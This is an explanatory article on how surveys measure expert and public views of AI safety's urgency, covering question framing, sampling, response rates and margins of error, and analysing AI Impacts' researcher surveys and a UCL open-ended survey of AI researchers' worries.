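# Surveys of Expert and Public Opinion on How Urgent AI Safety Is and Who Should Lead It

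## What the surveys ask and how to read their results

AI safety research aims mainly to reduce the risks of AI systems rather than to make them more capable. The risks range from everyday ones, such as biased or faulty software, to existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Since 2016, academics and pollsters have repeatedly asked AI researchers, safety specialists, policymakers and the public how urgent this work is, who should lead it and where it should begin. The results differ a good deal, partly because the groups disagree and partly because the questions vary.

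There are many polls on AI. Researchers at Purdue University and several partner universities have built a database of past poll questions called AI SHARE (the AI Survey Hub for Attitudes and Research Exchange). At launch it held 1,872 questions from 218 studies dated 2014 to 2023, according to *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025). Another collection, Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, holds 1,785 questions from 50 countries. But very few pollsters put the same questions to representative samples year after year, so most published figures show opinion at a single point in time, and each has its own question wording.

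### Three questions and four groups

How urgent AI safety is, who is responsible for it and which risks to address first are separate questions, and a person's answer to one does not determine their answers to the others. Someone who thinks AI safety is urgent may still trust companies to handle it. Two people who want the government in charge may disagree about whether to begin with cyberattacks or with discrimination in hiring software.

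Who answers also matters. AI researchers in general know the technology, but most of them work on something other than safety. Safety specialists know the risks best, but many entered the field because they already thought it important, so high concern among them partly reflects who becomes a specialist. Policymakers have the power to act but usually have less technical knowledge. The public will live with the consequences, but many people are answering questions about AI that they have never considered.

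### Four meanings of "urgent"

A questionnaire can measure urgency in at least four ways:

- a high rating when the questioner brings the subject up
- a high rank against other issues
- a wish for more money or staff than the work gets now
- a wish for action soon

In May 2026, Fox News asked voters to rate how urgent it is to regulate AI. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) instead has a ranking question, in which voters had to pick the single biggest issue facing the country from a list of 16.

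Two surveys with different questions can report very different levels of urgency among people with identical opinions. Suppose an engineer, Dana, rates AI safety 9 out of 10 for importance but names the cost of housing as the country's biggest problem. Dana also believes that safety teams already have as much money as they can spend well, and wants Congress to wait two years before passing any law. Dana's colleague Sam rates AI safety only 5 out of 10 but wants its budget doubled because it looks tiny. Both are being consistent, yet a pollster who asked for ratings would count Dana and not Sam among the people who find AI safety urgent, while a pollster who asked about budgets would do the reverse.

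### How the form of a question changes the answer

An open question lets respondents answer in their own words, while a closed question gives them a list. The choice can affect the results considerably. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll taken after the 2008 US presidential election that asked voters which one issue had mattered most to them. Among voters given a list that included the economy, 58% chose it, while only 35% of those asked the open version volunteered it. Of those who answered the open version, 43% named something that was not on the list. Likewise, many respondents may choose an AI risk from a list even if hardly anyone would volunteer it. However, more people skip open questions.

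Many AI polls use a forced choice, in which respondents must pick between stated alternatives. Support for one alternative therefore depends on what it is paired with. In January 2002, Pew Research Center asked whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 52% chose domestic policy while 34% chose foreign policy. When Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", only 33% chose domestic policy and 52% chose the war on terrorism.

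Pollsters who don't use a forced choice usually read out a statement and ask whether people agree. Some respondents, particularly those with less education or information, tend to agree with whatever they hear, so Pew prefers to offer two opposing statements. The same public could give a statement about AI 85% agreement when it is read out alone and 65% support when it is paired with an opposing one.

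A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording or format when its substance stays the same. In a 2005 Pew survey, 51% supported legal assisted dying when it was described as giving terminally ill patients "the means to end their lives", and 44% when it was described as helping them commit suicide. Other wording changes add information. In January 2003, 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question included the possibility of thousands of US military casualties. It is debatable whether that is a framing effect or a different question, and the same is true whenever an AI poll lists arguments for and against a policy before asking about it. Question order can also change answers. In December 2008, 78% of Americans were dissatisfied with the way things were going, compared with 88% of those who had just been asked about President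 Bush's performance.

Readers can also misinterpret results by ignoring the middle option. In one British government survey that Dreksler and colleagues cite, 43% of adults thought AI's risks and benefits were equal, 28% thought the risks were greater, and 14% thought the benefits were greater. Reporting only that pessimists outnumber optimists two to one would leave out the largest group.

These examples are mostly American and British, and the questions may work less well in other countries. In *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, Tahaei and colleagues (2024) reviewed 44 papers that used public surveys on AI and ran a pilot survey in six countries. They concluded that Western knowledge and values shape the design of such surveys, including how they present ethical concepts.

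Some researchers run a Delphi study instead of a single questionnaire. In a Delphi study, anonymous experts answer in several rounds, see one another's answers and reasons, and may revise their own.

### Whom surveyors can reach

A surveyor draws a sample from a sampling frame, which is a list of the people who could be chosen. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reports on 1,002 registered American voters whom pollsters picked at random from a national voter file. For adults in general, Pew uses a US Postal Service list of addresses that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population.

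A probability sample gives every member of the population a known chance of selection. A cheaper alternative is an opt-in panel, a pool of volunteers who signed up to take surveys, often for small payments. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2022) attributes the growing use of opt-in samples to the rising cost of probability sampling. Of the 112 studies in AI SHARE that Dreksler and colleagues break down by sample type, 18% used probability samples, 39% used online samples with some effort to make them resemble the population, and 43% used online samples with no such effort.

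AI bots are a new problem for opt-in panels. At AAPOR's 2026 conference, the pollster Gary Langer cited research that found signs of them in 6% to 19.6% of responses across several panels, and in 41% of responses from one panel. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, adds that marketplaces which pool hundreds of panels disclose little about how those panels recruit. Panels vary, so some opt-in polls may still be reliable, but pollsters need to show that theirs are.

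No official body keeps a register of AI researchers, because nobody needs a licence to work on AI. Surveyors therefore build their own lists, usually from conference programmes and published papers. For Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, researchers listed everyone who had presented or published at any of 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024 and appeared to live in the United States. They found 8,377 names and 7,933 email addresses. According to its *FAQ* on survey methods, the research group AI Impacts wrote in 2023 to every author it could reach from five leading conferences and one journal, around 20,000 people worldwide.

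The two lists overlap, but they define different populations. Pew's conferences included events on business, government and ethics, while AI Impacts used only technical research venues. Both lists leave out people who neither publish nor present, probably including many engineers whose employers keep their work secret. The meaning of "AI experts" in a headline therefore depends entirely on the survey's sampling frame.

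### Who answers

The response rate is the share of those invited who took part, and surveyors calculate it in different ways. Pew Research Center reports two rates for its August 2024 survey of the public. Of the 5,961 panel members it invited, 5,410 responded, or 91%. The rate falls to 3% when Pew also counts people who declined to join the panel or had since dropped out. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, surveyed 1,117 adults in May 2026. Its panel had a recruitment rate of 24.9%, and 26.4% of the members selected for this survey completed it. Multiplying the two gives 6.6%. Pew's 91% is not comparable with the 15% that AI Impacts reports for its 2023 survey of researchers, because Pew's figure covers only people already on its panel.

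A low response rate biases a survey's results only if the people who answer differ in opinion from those who do not. This error is called non-response bias, and its size is the share of people who did not answer multiplied by the difference in opinion. Suppose 15% of researchers answer a survey, and 60% of them call AI safety urgent. If only 40% of the other researchers would have said so, the true figure is 60 minus 0.85 × 20, or 43%. Surveyors cannot tell from the answers alone whether the two groups differ in opinion, so they look for indirect evidence, for instance by comparing the groups' jobs and backgrounds. People may also answer a survey but skip particular questions, and careful surveyors report those gaps separately.

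Pollsters usually correct for an unrepresentative sample by weighting the answers. Suppose half the adults in a town are under 50, and 100 people answer a poll, 80 of them older and 20 younger. The pollster counts each younger respondent as 2.5 people and each older one as 0.625, so that each half of the town contributes 50. This works if the younger people who answered think like the younger people who did not. It also requires knowing the make-up of the population, which census figures provide for the public but nobody has for AI experts. Pew Research Center therefore left its expert answers unweighted, and in its *Q&A* on the study, the researcher Brian Kennedy says they represent only the experts who responded.

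### Working a margin of error

The margin of error is how far a result is likely to fall from the true figure just because the pollster questioned a sample and not everyone. By convention, 95 out of 100 repetitions of the same poll would land within this margin. The margin is widest for results near 50%, where the formula for a simple random sample is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ n), with n the number of respondents. For 1,007 respondents, this gives 0.031, or ±3.1 percentage points.

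Yet a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, published in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), has a stated margin of ±4.2 percentage points. The likely reason is weighting. When some respondents count for more than others, the result depends more on those people and varies more by chance. The design effect measures this increase in variance. AAPOR (2016) gives a common approximation, which divides the standard deviation of the weights by their mean, squares the result and adds 1. In the imaginary town the design effect is 1.56, so the 100 weighted interviews are about as precise as 64 unweighted ones.

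The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect. The June poll's margin of 4.2 is about 1.36 times 3.1 (before rounding), and 1.36 squared is 1.85, so the poll seems to have had a design effect of about 1.85. Its 1,007 interviews would then give about the same precision as roughly 544 from a simple random sample. This is an inference, because the institute's methodology note does not show the calculation. It is plausible because the institute weighted by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. For comparison, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reports a design effect of 1.67 and a margin of ±3.48 for a poll of 1,320 adults that summer.

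The stated margin of error applies to one percentage in the full sample. The margin for the gap between two answers to the same question is roughly double, so in a poll with a margin of ±4.2, a lead of 48% to 43% could easily be chance. Subgroups have even larger margins. With 200 respondents, the simple formula gives ±6.9, and a design effect of 1.85 would raise that to about ±9.

These calculations assume a random sample. The June poll was opt-in, and according to AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a margin of sampling error does not apply to opt-in polls. Pollsters may still publish a measure of precision for such a poll if they explain the model behind it, but that measure assumes that weighting has removed every relevant difference between the volunteers and the population. Pew's expert survey has a margin of ±3.1 percentage points for 1,013 respondents,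 although Pew wrote to every address on its list rather than drawing a random sample. The larger uncertainty comes from the roughly 87% of those addresses that yielded no completed survey.

Margins of this kind don't account for non-response or question wording, because the formula contains only the number of respondents and, at most, their weights. If everyone who dislikes a survey's sponsor ignores the invitation, or if a question is worded to favor one answer, interviewing ten times as many people shrinks the margin but doesn't correct the bias. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, propose a broader measure based on the largest error that sampling and non-response could together produce. Without assumptions about the people who didn't respond, that error can be very large. In the imaginary survey of researchers, where 15% responded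 and 60% of them called AI safety urgent, the true figure could be anything from 9% to 94%.

Real errors are usually far smaller than that. Election polls give some idea of their size, because an official count follows. One group of researchers studied more than 4,000 state-level polls from 1998 to 2014 and suggested doubling the stated margin of error. *Building Trust Through More Realistic Expectations* (Kennedy, 2024) reports this proposal with some sympathy. Doubling would turn the June poll's ±4.2 into ±8.4. Even that is a rough guide for questions about AI safety, because many people have less settled views on it than on candidates, and no official count will show how far off the polls were.

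## Researchers who publish at leading AI conferences

AI Impacts, which Katja Grace leads, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the source of the often repeated claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. In 2023, 70% of respondents said society should prioritise AI safety research more.

AI Impacts published the results of its 2024 wave, which had 1,580 respondents, in 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums them up in its title as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The 2024 wave was smaller than the 2023 wave, which had 2,778 respondents, although AI Impacts wrongly calls the 2024 wave the largest survey of AI researchers conducted at the time. The response rate probably fell too. AI Impacts says it gave tens of thousands of people who didn't want to take part in 2024 a link for explaining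 why. If there were at least 20,000 of them, the response rate was at most about 7%, half the 2023 rate.

### How the survey works

The 2023 wave, which ran from 5 to 24 October, is the main source of detail on safety. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of those addresses, 1,607 didn't work, and 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 people answered, a response rate of 15%. The smaller 2022 wave went to a random half of the people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and 17% of those contacted answered.

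Respondents in 2023 could claim $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, for a survey that took a median of 16 minutes. The team first offered payment to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The group offered payment answered at a much higher rate, and the team then extended the offer to everyone. It also sent several reminders.

The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that people who worry about AI would have no special reason to take part. But it included some of the researchers' names and affiliations and links to earlier waves of the survey, so a curious recipient could have worked out that it would ask about risk.

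Most questions went to a random subset of respondents to keep the survey short, so only 1,329 people answered the question about safety research, and the others never saw it. Random assignment also let the team measure framing effects by giving different people different versions of a question. Some of these effects were very large. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. When the question asked about every occupation instead, which is nearly the same event, the date was 2116, almost 70 years later.

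### How many want more safety research

The questionnaire defines AI safety research as AI-related research "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" rather than at improving their capabilities. The definition excludes reductions in risk that come from making the systems more capable. Respondents were asked how much society should prioritise this research compared with now, and chose one of five answers ranging from "much less" to "much more".

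| Wave | All respondents | Answered the safety question | Wanted safety research prioritised more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 167 | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 263 | 68% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 1,329 | 70% |

The rise of 19 percentage points between 2016 and 2022 is too large for chance to explain. If these were simple random samples, the margin of error on the difference would be about 9 points. The further 2-point rise in 2023 could easily be noise, because the margin of error there is about 6 points.

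The 2022 wave closed on 3 August, about four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so most of the change came before the public excitement about AI, perhaps several years before. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports on a 2019 survey of researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, 68% of whom already wanted AI safety prioritised more. The comparison is loose, because that survey defined safety "broadly" and two of its authors had also worked on the 2016 wave. Still, the public debate of 2023, which included two widely signed open letters on AI risk, doesn't seem to have changed researchers' views much on this question.

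Grace and colleagues show the split between "more" and "much more" only in a chart. The chart's scale ends at 40%, so each answer probably got between 30% and 40% in 2023. In a post that DailyAI quotes, AI Impacts reported that the share choosing "much more" had grown a lot since 2016.

It was easy for respondents to agree that society should do more safety research, because the question didn't mention the cost or ask what should get less. An answer of "more" could mean 5% more money or ten times as much. Respondents also had to judge how much priority safety research already gets. That level has risen since 2016, so "more" in 2023 meant an increase from a higher starting point. TIME's profile *Katja Grace* goes too far in suggesting that researchers all agree on this, since three in ten wanted safety research to have the same priority as now or less.

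The definition is also broad enough to cover very different worries. Respondents saw four examples of safety research, and half of those in 2023 saw a fifth, about bias in AI systems. The extra example made no difference to their answers.

A separate question suggests which risks they had in mind. The team described 11 scenarios to 1,345 respondents and asked how much concern each deserved over the next 30 years. These were the five that most often drew "substantial" or "extreme" concern:

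- AI making it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes (86%)
- AI systems manipulating public opinion on a large scale (79%)
- AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses (73%)
- authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations (73%)
- AI worsening economic inequality (71%)

The scenario in which a powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe came seventh in the team's ordering. Much of the support for safety research therefore probably comes from people who worry mainly about what humans will do with AI. It's hard to be sure, since a respondent might find a scenario concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both.

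In 2023, 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. But respondents had technical doubts of their own, and only 20% thought it likely or very likely that users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices.

### An important problem, but not a more valuable one to work on today

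The survey also has three questions about what is now usually called the alignment problem. They follow a summary of computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2014 argument that with advanced AI, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you ...". For example, a very capable system told to shorten a hospital's waiting list could do so by making appointments almost impossible to book. The more capable the system, the more harm it could do by pursuing a badly specified goal.

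In 2023, 54% of respondents called this either a very important problem (41%) or one of the most important in the field (13%). While 57% thought it harder or much harder than other problems in AI, most did not think it more valuable to work on today than those problems. The 2022 answers followed the same pattern, and researchers in both surveys rated the problem as more important, more urgent and harder than researchers had in 2016.

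A respondent who thinks an extra hour on alignment is worth the same as an extra hour on anything else in AI has no reason to move researchers to alignment, but could still be among the 70% who support more safety research, because safety research includes other work. For example, a computer vision researcher might think alignment will matter enormously once machines can do everything that humans can, but expect that to happen around 2047 and think the work will be easier when researchers have more advanced systems to study. She might also want far more research now on detecting deepfakes. She would then call alignment very important, rate it as no more valuable to work on today than other problems, and still want society to prioritise safety research more.

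The survey did not collect explanations for these answers, so nobody knows how many respondents reason like Priya. But the question about today's work is the better test of urgency, because it concerns timing and has respondents compare alignment with something else. By that test, most AI researchers in 2023 did not regard alignment as urgent. The 70% figure covers AI safety in a broad sense, so it is not evidence that most researchers want their field to turn to alignment.

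### How fast AI should advance

The 2023 respondents wanted more safety research but did not generally want to slow AI down. They were asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming any change in speed would affect all projects equally.

| Preferred speed | Share |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
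| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

Among respondents, 35% preferred slower progress and 39% preferred faster. Some people oppose a slowdown because they expect rival companies or countries to ignore it. That reason did not apply here, because the question was about a change in pace across all projects, but there was still no majority for slowing down.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The question differed from the one in the earlier survey, so the two results can't show whether opinion has changed. People can want the most advanced projects to slow down while hoping for faster progress elsewhere in AI.

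Respondents to the 2023 survey considered the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct, as in 2022 and 2016. Interviews from August and September 2025 suggest more alarm, at least among prominent researchers. According to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 of the 25 leading researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Twenty-five people are too few to represent the field, but the risk had become much less hypothetical since 2023.

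### The 5% estimate

Almost every respondent in 2023 answered two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. For the first, they had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The median answer for the worst of these, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5%, and the mean was 9%. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists also put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

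The team randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of the second question. In all three, the team asked for the probability of human extinction or of a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the human species.

| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 51% |
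| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The median in the middle row, for extinction caused by losing control of AI, is twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general. Losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. A difference between 5% and 10% in this survey can therefore come from the wording alone, and asking for odds instead of percentages might produce much lower numbers.

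News reports often shorten this result to a 5% chance of extinction, although the figure also covers disempowerment, which could include a future where everyone survives but humans no longer have any say over what happens. Grace acknowledges that it's unclear how much of the probability was for literal extinction, and that some respondents wrote in other risks.

The median probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, however, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Support for safety research did not fall. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, the median was only 2%, yet 68% of respondents wanted safety prioritised more. So researchers' support for safety work doesn't seem to depend much on how likely they think such outcomes are.

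### What the other 85% might think

Only 15% of the people contacted in 2023 for Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) took part. One reader objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently.

Only 15% of the researchers contacted answered the survey, and 70% of those wanted more safety research. The share among all the researchers contacted could therefore be as low as 10.5%, if none of those who didn't answer agreed, or as high as 95.5%, if all of them did.

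Neither extreme is believable, though. For the true figure to be as low as 50%, people who want more safety research would have to be 2.3 times as likely to answer as everyone else, for example if 21% of them answered and only 9% of the others did. If they were 1.5 times as likely, the true figure would be 61%.

#### People who left early

Few respondents quit when they reached the questions about risk, although we would expect many unconcerned researchers to do so if they disliked this kind of survey. In 2023, 95% of respondents finished, and people answered on average 96% of the questions they saw. In 2022, only 73% finished.

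These figures leave out another 492 people who opened the 2023 survey and answered nothing. They could see up to three pages of questions, and some may have left because the third mentioned human extinction. Even if all 492 opposed giving safety research more priority, support among everyone who opened the survey would be 59%.

Most of the uncertainty is about the roughly 15,000 people who never opened the survey. The invitation's vagueness matters so much because they had nothing else to judge the survey by. In 2022 Grace sent the invitation under different affiliations and logos, including those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for its concern about extinction from AI. Every combination of logos drew an early response rate of 8% to 9%. Rates varied more between affiliations, but Grace could not distinguish any pattern from chance. Grace says this was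 not a careful experiment.

#### Who took part

The team looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

These gaps may have little effect on the results. Women made up about 10% of the researchers and 7% of the sample. If their support for safety research differed from men's by 20 points, correcting their share would change the overall figure by 0.6 points. The shortage of people from industry is more worrying, since many of them build the most advanced systems. The team found that most of these characteristics had no significant association with forecasts about human-level AI or its effects, but it did not report the same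 check for the question on safety priority. This evidence therefore supports the 5% median better than it supports the 70% figure.

The bias could also go in the opposite direction. People who were undergraduates in Asia gave higher estimates of the chance of extinction or disempowerment, so a sample with more people from Asia might look more worried. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the separate possibility that expert surveys attract too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

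#### People who had hardly thought about it

Grace's strongest evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. At most, the subject had come up in conversation a few times. They seem unlikely to have taken part because they were passionate about AI risk, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. Only about 10% of all respondents said they had thought about the subject "a great deal".

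This is good evidence that committed worriers did not create the 5% median, but weaker evidence about committed sceptics, who may have stayed away. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who declined why, and only 12 answered. Two said they declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as campaigns to slow AI down. It would matter if one in six of all non-respondents felt that way, but we can't infer much about tens of thousands of people from 12 volunteers.

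The invitation did not mention risk, and AI Impacts paid people regardless of their opinions, so selection bias seems unlikely to have turned a minority view into a 70% majority. A true figure of around 60% would be much less surprising.

### Objections to the questions and the funding

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes several researchers who think the main problem is the questionnaire. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He objected that many of them reflected an "AI-doomer" point of view, and that some made respondents assume that someone will eventually build machines that outperform humans at everything. He argued that once people accept that assumption, almost any answer can support an alarming conclusion.

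This is a fair criticism of the question about long-run effects on humanity. It applies less to the three extinction questions, which mention only future AI advances or systems and still had median answers of 5% to 10%. The question on safety research does not depend on assumptions about future machines.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, did take part and later regretted it. He complained that the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen, what the AI systems involved could do, or when they would exist. He is right, and this limits how the answers can be used. A respondent thinking of an engineered pandemic and one thinking of a slow loss of political control may both write 5%, but they would want different safety research. Grace defends the survey in more modest terms than the headlines used. Grace argues that even rough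 guesses are enough to disprove the frequent claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable and thinks they should lead to more careful analysis, which Dietterich also wants.

Van Erven's larger complaint is that vague talk of extinction distracts people from "mundane but much more urgent issues". Other critics of the focus on extinction give discrimination, privacy and labour rights as examples. Grace replies that the survey doesn't need to exclude other concerns, and that the risks together make a stronger case for caution. The respondents' priorities were closer to van Erven's than the coverage suggested. They were most concerned about false information, and half of them saw questions about everyday risks before any mention of extinction. The headlines in January 2024 were nevertheless about the 5%. A survey of AI researchers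 can't settle whether attention to extinction takes attention away from present harms.

The critics also cite the surveys' funding. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2022 and 2023 waves, and Effective Altruism Funds has supported AI Impacts. The effective altruism movement tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, says some people in AI are uneasy about letting this movement set the agenda.

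Grace answers that money for this kind of survey has been easy to find, so AI Impacts has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money goes to respondents, and Grace argues that it would be strange to spend around $100,000 on reducing bias and then reintroduce it to please a funder. Grace has also written about the arguments against expecting AI to destroy humanity, and says colleagues at AI Impacts hold a wide range of views.

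These are reasonable answers to the charge that the group distorted its results. The team also registered its 2023 analysis in advance and published the questions and anonymised data, so sceptics can check the numbers. But funders can influence a survey even if nobody distorts the results, because they choose which projects to support. A group with different backers might have written three versions of a question about workers' rights and only one about extinction.

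Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, raised a different objection, that the survey left out FAccT and AIES, the leading conferences on AI and ethics. She also suspected that busy senior researchers would ignore the invitation, as she had. The citation figures suggest that she was right, although seniority made little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes. Her objection about the conferences is harder to dismiss, because many specialists in AI's present harms publish there and their answers might have changed which risks ranked highest.

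## What AI researchers say worries them most

AI Impacts asked researchers to estimate the probability of human extinction. A team at University College London (UCL) instead asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the answers by theme. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk, while about three times as many mentioned people deliberately using AI to cause harm.

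The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The team analysed 4,260 responses, 3,718 of which included an answer to the open question.

### Who took part

The team found people to survey through arXiv, a free online repository where researchers post papers, often before peer review. The team collected 43,325 papers submitted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four categories: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language. These papers had 165,226 authors, and the team emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random.

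This is a much broader population than the one AI Impacts surveyed, which was limited to people who had published at leading conferences. It includes scientists who use AI as a tool in other fields and social scientists who study its effects, which partly addresses Margaret Mitchell's complaint about who was missing from the AI Impacts survey. But some respondents had only a loose connection with AI. 75% said their job mostly involved it, 20% said "somewhat", and most of the rest said "slightly".

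The team chose arXiv partly because researchers in companies and the public sector use it. Even so, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. A quarter worked in the United States, 11% in the UK and only 8% in China, perhaps partly because the questionnaire was in English.

### One survey, several response rates

O'Donovan and colleagues give their response rate as 7.6%, while Katja Grace gives it as 4% in the AI Impacts FAQ. Both figures are correct because they are calculated from different groups of people.

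| Stage | People | Share of the 99,516 invited |
|---|---|---|
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Answered the open question | 3,718 | 3.7% |

Grace compares the 4% response rate with AI Impacts' 15% in 2023, but this is a little unfair. The 15% counts everyone who answered at least one question, while the 4% counts only people whose answers the UCL team used. For completed surveys, the rates were 14% for AI Impacts and 5.3% for the UCL team. AI Impacts also excluded addresses that didn't work from its total, whereas the UCL team divided by everyone it had invited. Some of the papers the UCL team used were more than four years old, so many of their authors' addresses may have been out of date.

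Still, AI Impacts, which offered respondents $50, clearly got a better response rate than the UCL team, which offered nothing. In the 2019 survey for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 524 of 3,030 machine-learning researchers (17%) responded.

Grace also objects that the UCL team apparently discarded 20% of the completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues explain that they kept only those from people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form. The other 1,058 were therefore probably dropped for lack of consent, although it's odd that so many people finished a survey without agreeing to take part. Grace complains too that the team chose the survey population itself and wasn't transparent about it. The 2026 paper addresses much of this complaint by giving the categories, dates and number of authors.

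Grace's most serious objection is that O'Donovan and colleagues reported no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias. They did send two reminders, but unlike AI Impacts, they didn't compare respondents with non-respondents. They accept that people interested in such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative of the field.

Yet only a very large bias would change the main result. If researchers who worry most about existential risk were half as likely to answer as everyone else, their true share would be 6.6% instead of 3.4%, still well below the share for malicious use. The way the team sorted the answers matters more than this bias.

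### How the team sorted the answers

The team first tried software that groups texts by topic, but found it unhelpful. One researcher then read a tenth of the answers and drew up 65 categories, which the team discussed and reduced to 51. These included one for irrelevant answers and one for answers that fitted nowhere else. The team then sorted all the answers by hand, placing each in up to three categories, even though the question asked for one worry.

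In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes spending a summer reading the answers as the primary coder and acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. The team does not report having a second person sort the same answers independently, a common check on such judgements.

These are some of the categories:

| Category | Share of answers |
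|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The shares for all the categories add up to about 137%, so the average answer went into roughly 1.4 of them.

Some of the categories are hard to tell apart. "Malicious use" means intentional harm and "misuse" means incorrect or inappropriate use, but the team's example of misuse is an answer about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds more like malicious use. If a researcher feared that terrorists would use AI to create a pandemic, the team might have counted that as malicious use, however many deaths the researcher had in mind.

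### How much the 3% depends on the categories

Five of the categories in the table could contain worries about AI systems that become too powerful or escape human control: alignment and control, existential risk, advanced AI, safety, and disempowerment. Their shares add up to 12.0%, but each answer could go into as many as three categories. From the published percentages, we can therefore tell only that between 4.0% and 12.0% of answers fell into at least one of the five.

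The choice of categories also affects comparisons with other surveys. The UCL team defined existential risk as a fear that advanced AI could cause "catastrophic or irreversible harm", and put the loss of human agency under disempowerment. AI Impacts asked about extinction and permanent, severe disempowerment in a single question. Adding the two UCL categories would give at most 4.4%.

The 12% figure doesn't measure how many researchers worry most about extinction. Under "advanced AI", one researcher wrote only that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks) is the "most interesting" worry. Someone who worries about alignment may be thinking of a hospital that relies on a badly designed system today.

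Combined in the same way, malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use add up to 26.8%, and O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of them. Worries about how people use AI were therefore much more common than worries about advanced AI, even if we count the full 12% for advanced AI.

Karanam's observation that existential risk missed the top ten is less reliable, because such a ranking depends partly on how finely the coders divide each subject. If the team had merged existential risk with alignment and control, the combined category could have had as much as 7.4%, enough for fourth place, just ahead of jobs.

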